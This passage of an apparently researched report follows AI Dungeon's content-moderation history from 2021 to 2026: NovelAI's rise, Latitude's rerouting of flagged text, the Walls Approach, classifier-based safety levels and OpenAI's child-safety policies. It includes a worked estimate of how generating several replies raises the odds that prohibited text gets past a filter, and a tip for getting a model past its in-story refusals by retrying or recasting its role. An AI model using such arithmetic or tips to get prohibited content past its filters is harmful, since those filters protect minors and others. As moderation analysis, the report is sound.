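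Unlike OpenAI, EleutherAI could not cut NovelAI off or order it to install a filter, and NovelAI did not have to send stories to a provider that might pass them on. This also meant that no provider could intervene if customers used the service for the kind of content that had started the crisis.

Players gave up some things by moving to NovelAI. Dragon subscribers moved to a much smaller model. Free players had been using a less capable version of GPT-3, so they probably lost less quality, but NovelAI expected them to pay. It still has no free version, only a trial of 50 text actions, according to NovelAI's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Players also left behind AI Dungeon's library of more than 70,000 public scenarios, although Latitude had turned off browsing by the middle of May.

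Players could also switch to HoloAI, a similar online service, or KoboldAI, a free program they could run on their own computers. Those who ran KoboldAI at home did not have to send their stories to any company, but they needed a suitable graphics card and some patience with the setup.

CoreWeave reported that NovelAI reached 40,000 registered users and more than 10,000 active subscribers in its first months. These numbers come from a marketing article about how well CoreWeave's servers had worked for NovelAI, so CoreWeave had reason to make its customer look successful. CoreWeave (2022) later announced a joint venture with Anlatan, the company behind NovelAI, to sell access to open models, including a new one that EleutherAI had trained on CoreWeave's machines. Utah Business had no such stake in NovelAI, but its figure counted members of a free Discord server, who were not necessarily customers.

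CoreWeave's figures, if accurate, suggest that only a small share of AI Dungeon's players left for NovelAI. Walton had reported over a million monthly users in August 2020. NovelAI's 40,000 users would be less than 4% of that, and not all of them came from AI Dungeon. The loss may have been more serious among paying players, since 10,000 subscriptions is a lot for a game that most people played for free. Latitude never said how many subscribers it had, so outsiders cannot work out what share it lost.

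The rush to NovelAI's Discord server suggests that players wanted to leave more because of the crisis than because of the new technology. GPT-Neo had been available for five weeks by then, and Utah Business could still find no established competitor to AI Dungeon. The people who joined the server had not seen any of NovelAI's writing, so it could not have won them over. Most of them had also joined before the excerpts appeared on 4chan, so the filter, the manual review and the voting flaw had been enough to make them look for something else.

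But they could leave only because EleutherAI had released its models. If Latitude had introduced the same filter in the fall of 2020, a new company would have had to offer players GPT-2 or spend months training its own model. GPT-J probably helped NovelAI keep the customers it gained from the crisis, since the service was already using that model when CoreWeave counted 10,000 subscribers. A competitor would likely have appeared eventually even without the crisis, because open-weight models also let developers avoid OpenAI's fees. Because of the crisis, one appeared sooner and had thousands of interested people before it had a product.

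NovelAI is still in business in 2026 and still builds on other companies' open-weight models. Its largest model, Xialong, is a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.6 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. It has 355 billion parameters, about twice as many as the GPT-3 model that players gave up in 2021.

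## How moderation changed, August 2021 to 2026

In mid-August 2021, about two months after NovelAI launched, Latitude announced a new agreement with OpenAI. Until then, a player whose text triggered OpenAI's filter could not continue the story. According to the announcement, which Techdirt quoted, Latitude's "own AI models" would now handle requests that triggered the filter.

Text that passed OpenAI's filter still went to GPT-3, but text that failed now went to one of Latitude's models, under Latitude's narrower rules. Those rules allowed violence and consensual sex between adults, so a sword fight that OpenAI's filter rejected could continue. Latitude also expected fewer incorrect flags.

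This slowed replies whenever the game switched models. The writing probably got worse too, because the open-weight models of the time were far smaller than GPT-3 and Latitude probably had no comparable model of its own. A Dragon subscriber might therefore get the weaker model just as a battle began.

The agreement kept rejected text away from OpenAI's model but did not settle whether any model should write it. This hardly mattered for a sword fight, but both companies prohibited sexual content involving children, and sending such a scene to a different model did not stop it. Latitude still needed its own filter that could distinguish prohibited scenes from innocent ones, which its rushed attempt in April had failed to do.

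Latitude ended manual review the same month. On AI Dungeon's help page about the episode, Latitude says it agreed with players that reading their adventures invaded their privacy. It also says OpenAI had required the reading, so either OpenAI dropped the requirement or Latitude stopped complying with it. The timing suggests that the new agreement also covered manual review, but Latitude does not say so.

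### New providers

Latitude then replaced OpenAI as its main provider with AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that sold access to its own language models. AI21 launched its Jurassic-1 model in August 2021, and according to its article *How Latitude scaled production of their gaming worlds while reducing costs* (2022), Latitude got in touch soon afterwards. Neither the article nor Latitude's help page dates the switch, so it happened between that launch and December 2022, when the article appeared.

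AI21 attributes the move to OpenAI's restrictions on violence, which got in the way of "quests, swords, and fights," and to the high cost of running GPT-3 for thousands of daily players. AI21's article is marketing, but both complaints match what Latitude and others had described. The largest Jurassic-1 model had 178 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3. After some experiments, Latitude moved to a version with 17 billion, which was cheaper and faster. It spent part of the savings on Hydra, a feature that generated several replies to each action and picked the best.

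Latitude also began using GPT-J, the same open-weight model as its new competitor. An undated Latitude roadmap lists a new version of Griffin, the game's smaller model, fine-tuned from GPT-J. A new version of Dragon, the larger model, was still to come. In the roadmap, Latitude also announced that players could publish and search for stories again.

OpenAI's models later returned to the game as one option among several. By February 2024, Latitude's *AI Versions and Updates* listed ChatGPT and GPT-4 Turbo alongside open-weight models such as Mixtral and MythoMax. A provider could now withdraw its model without shutting down the game.

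### The Walls Approach

In 2022 Latitude published the policy it calls the Walls Approach. It limits what the AI will write and does not punish players for what happens in their unpublished stories. Latitude's *How does content moderation work?* describes the process, which runs as follows on each turn:

1. The player types an action, and the game sends the model a readable copy of the parts of the story it needs.
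2. The model generates several possible replies.
3. A filter checks them, and the game drops any that fail.
4. If a reply passes, the player sees it and the story continues.
5. If none passes, the player sees a message explaining what happened and suggesting ways to go on.

Latitude does not flag, suspend or ban anyone for hitting these limits in unpublished single-player games, and it says people never review such cases. In 2021 a failed check could end in a ban, whereas under the Walls Approach the player usually gets a different reply.

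Generating several replies also makes the filter's mistakes less disruptive. Suppose a filter wrongly rejects 1 innocent reply in 100, and the game generates three replies per turn (both numbers are invented). If the mistakes were independent, the filter would reject all three only once in

100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 turns.

The real benefit is smaller because all three replies continue the same scene. If a filter misclassifies a story about a school, it will probably misclassify every continuation of it.

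The extra replies also give prohibited text more chances to get through. Suppose a player has steered the story so that all three replies break the rule, and the filter catches 90% of such replies. With one reply, the chance of a miss is 10%. With three, again assuming independent mistakes, the chance that at least one gets past the filter is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%.

So Latitude needs a filter that rarely misses prohibited text, even though it can afford more false positives than before.

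Published content has much stricter rules. Latitude's *AI Dungeon Community Guidelines* cover public adventures, scenarios (story openings that other people can play), cover images, comments, usernames and profiles. Before a player publishes a scenario, an AI tool rates it Everyone, Teen, Mature or Unrated, and the player can ask for a human to check the rating.

The guidelines prohibit sexual content involving real or fictional minors, and a disclaimer that every character is an adult does not exempt content if the context implies otherwise. They also ban several kinds of sexual content between adults that the Walls Approach does not block in private play, including anything non-consensual. Moderators can remove or re-rate the content and stop its author from publishing. For especially serious or frequent violations, or for evading a publishing restriction, they can ban the author from the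 platform.

This is close to the distinction that Mimi and other players had drawn in 2021 between published and private stories.

### The game's safeguards in 2026

The Walls Approach is still in force. The community guidelines, whose changelog runs to November 2025, apply it to private and unlisted stories. Players can now choose how strictly the game limits other kinds of content.

The old safe mode never gave players the control they wanted, and some still ran into uncomfortable scenes with it on. Latitude replaced it as part of Phoenix, a new version of the game that was running by October 2023, according to Latitude's *Product Updates*. The replacement has three levels. Safe blocks sexual, hateful and violent content, Moderate reduces it, and Mature leaves it unfiltered. Latitude's *Managing content safety in AI Dungeon* compares the levels to the film ratings PG, PG-13 and R. Safe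 is the default, and players must confirm that they are at least 18 to choose Mature.

To apply the levels, the game sends the model's output to Hive, an outside company whose classifier (software that sorts text into categories) gives it a safety score. If the score doesn't meet the threshold the player chose, the game offers another reply or reports a problem. Unlike the word list behind the old safe mode, this kind of classifier can take a whole passage into account. Latitude admits that judging AI-generated text is a very hard problem that "we haven't done well on in the past."

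Hive is another company that receives players' stories. Latitude says Hive deletes the text immediately after scoring it, and that nobody there looks at it or uses it for training. Players have to trust that this is true, as they did with OpenAI before the Taskup leak.

The filter for sexual content involving minors applies even at the Mature level. Latitude's *What are the AI Safety Settings?* acknowledges that the filter makes mistakes. A player who thinks the filter is wrong can press a button to carry on, and the game then sends the story "anonymously" for review to improve the filter. Latitude does not explain whether the passage that triggered the filter can then continue unchanged. If it can, players can also use the button to carry on when they know the filter was right.

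The button also seems to conflict with Latitude's promise that people never review these cases. Latitude's *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?* says staff read players' text only with permission, when a player asks for support or submits feedback. Latitude may count pressing the button as permission, or software may review the cases. A story can identify its player even without a username, as the Taskup leak suggested.

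Latitude now encrypts stories too, but its model, like NovelAI's, still has to receive them as readable text. The game also decrypts a story whenever a user's device requests it, so a flaw like the one in the voting function might still send readable stories to the wrong person.

Some refusals come from the model itself rather than from Latitude or Hive. A model may reply within the story that it is sorry but cannot continue. The model's maker probably trained it to refuse certain requests, though Latitude calls the reply a "hallucination" caused by censored training data. A company that writes its own moderation rules therefore still inherits some of the model maker's. Latitude suggests trying again or telling the model that it is a writing assistant.

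### What Latitude gave up

Players have clearly gained privacy. Latitude no longer bans anyone over unpublished single-player stories, which rules out wrongful bans for them. It is less clear how often the filter still interrupts innocent stories. In 2023 AI Dungeon said players "rarely have issues" with it, but gave no figures.

In exchange, Latitude gave up most of its ability to notice someone who keeps trying to generate prohibited content. In the invented example above, a player who steered the story toward prohibited content ten times would have about a 96% chance of getting at least one prohibited reply past the filter. In 2021, repeated flags would have drawn attention to that account, but now there are no flags to count and no penalty for trying again.

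This runs against common advice on child safety. The Wilson Center's *Combatting AI-Generated CSAM* reports that experts want AI developers and providers to track and report inputs and outputs containing child sexual abuse material, as many companies with closed models do. Keeping children off a service does not remove the risk either. The Tech Coalition, an industry child-safety group, points out in *Your generative AI product is evolving fast* that adults can still generate and share such material, and that children may get in through shared devices or borrowed accounts.

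Much of this advice concerns images and material that people share. The case for reading private fiction is weaker, especially when the filter is usually wrong, as the first one may well have been. The hardest situation for the Walls Approach is a player who repeatedly writes about a real child. Those stories might be a sign that someone outside the game is in danger, but Latitude has set up its moderation so that it does not see them.

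Latitude could count failed checks for each account without reading any stories. But daily players would accumulate more false positives, so a high count alone would be poor grounds for a ban. To check whether the failures were real violations, Latitude would have to read the stories again.

### How outsiders recorded the case

The Trust & Safety Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with how online services handle harmful content, wrote a case study of AI Dungeon that Techdirt republished. The foundation asks how effective blocklists can be when a program can produce endless new text, and whether companies should apply the same standards to private content as to published content, but it does not judge Latitude. Latitude later answered no to the second question, but the study ends with the August 2021 rerouting and does not cover the Walls Approach.

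The study presents the rerouting as the solution to overblocking, which is fair for OpenAI's broader filter. It is less reliable on the origin of the content problems, which it dates to GPT-3. Players had complained about unwanted sexual scenes in December 2019, when the game still ran on GPT-2. The study does recognize that the model sometimes produced this content without players asking for it.

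The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI, blames only the players in its title for the case: "Players Manipulated GPT-3-Powered Game to Generate Sexually Explicit Material Involving Children." The entry's only source is WIRED's article, as the database's *Report 2276* shows, yet WIRED had also described players who ran into sexual scenes they had not asked for.

The entry's labels are inconsistent with its title. In the Japanese version, *インシデント 402* (Incident 402), an automatic classification lists the AI as the main cause and marks the outcome as unintentional. The entry lists Latitude as the harmed party, but not the players whom Latitude wrongly banned or whose stories leaked. Anyone who used the database to count AI incidents would find a case of misuse by customers and miss the two companies' failures.

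### OpenAI's later tools and rules

OpenAI published its own account of misuse in a March 2022 post. It had prepared mainly for dangers such as political disinformation and malware, but the misuse it found was more varied and included spam for dubious medical products and roleplay of racist fantasies. OpenAI said it had stopped "hundreds of actors" from misusing GPT-3. It had also built classifiers for erotic content, hate speech and violence, among other categories, and used them to clean the training data for later models. Latitude's complaint was about unsafe data in GPT-3, but OpenAI did not mention Latitude or AI Dungeon in the post.

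*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, August 2022) described how OpenAI built a classifier to moderate text. It covered sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and the researchers reported that their method produced better classifiers than those already on the market. Some prohibited content is rare, which makes examples hard to find. If 1 passage in 100,000 breaks a rule, people labeling passages at random would have to read about 100,000 to find one. The researchers therefore used active learning, in which software selects the passages most worth labeling next. The abstract does not mention AI Dungeon.

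OpenAI's rules now spell out what they left vague in early 2021. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) states that the ban on sexualizing minors covers fictional stories, and that OpenAI bans accounts that try to generate such stories. OpenAI's own trained staff review content only after a classifier has flagged it. When OpenAI detects a deployer's customer trying to generate child sexual abuse or exploitation material, it notifies the deployer, who can fix the problem by banning that customer. If the deployer lets a persistent pattern continue, OpenAI bans the deployer.

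This would be hard to combine with the Walls Approach. If OpenAI treats written fiction the same way in notices to deployers, a company using its models could not promise customers that they will never be banned for what they do in private. Latitude could avoid the conflict by using other providers' models, but it was offering OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo in 2024 and does not explain how its promise applies to that model.

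OpenAI now also gives deployers more help than Latitude had. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises them to plan safeguards from the start instead of adding them to a finished product. It points them to a moderation service with a category for written sexual content involving minors, and recommends involving people in review. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that deployers attach a scrambled identifier for each customer to their requests, so that OpenAI can trace abuse to one person and is less likely to disrupt service for everyone else. These identifiers address the threat Latitude faced in 2021, when some players' stories put the whole game at risk. However, neither the developer guide nor the 2025 post mentions AI Dungeon, and nothing in these documents shows that the case led to the changes.

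OpenAI added to its child-safety measures in 2026. In March it released ready-made policies that developers can use to protect teenagers, including some on graphic sexual content and romantic roleplay (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens*, 2026). On November 16 it announced a new detection tool (OpenAI, *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*). Four days later it revised its usage policies to clarify its protections for children and teenagers (OpenAI, *November 2026 Usage Policies update*, 2026).

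OpenAI has moved more slowly on fiction for adults than AI Dungeon, which lets players generate erotic scenes once they confirm that they are adults. eWeek's *OpenAI Eases Rules* reported that Altman planned to let verified adults generate erotica in ChatGPT and did not want to block certain fiction for them. After repeated delays, the plan had no launch date in September 2026, and ChatGPT's existing limits on erotica still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).
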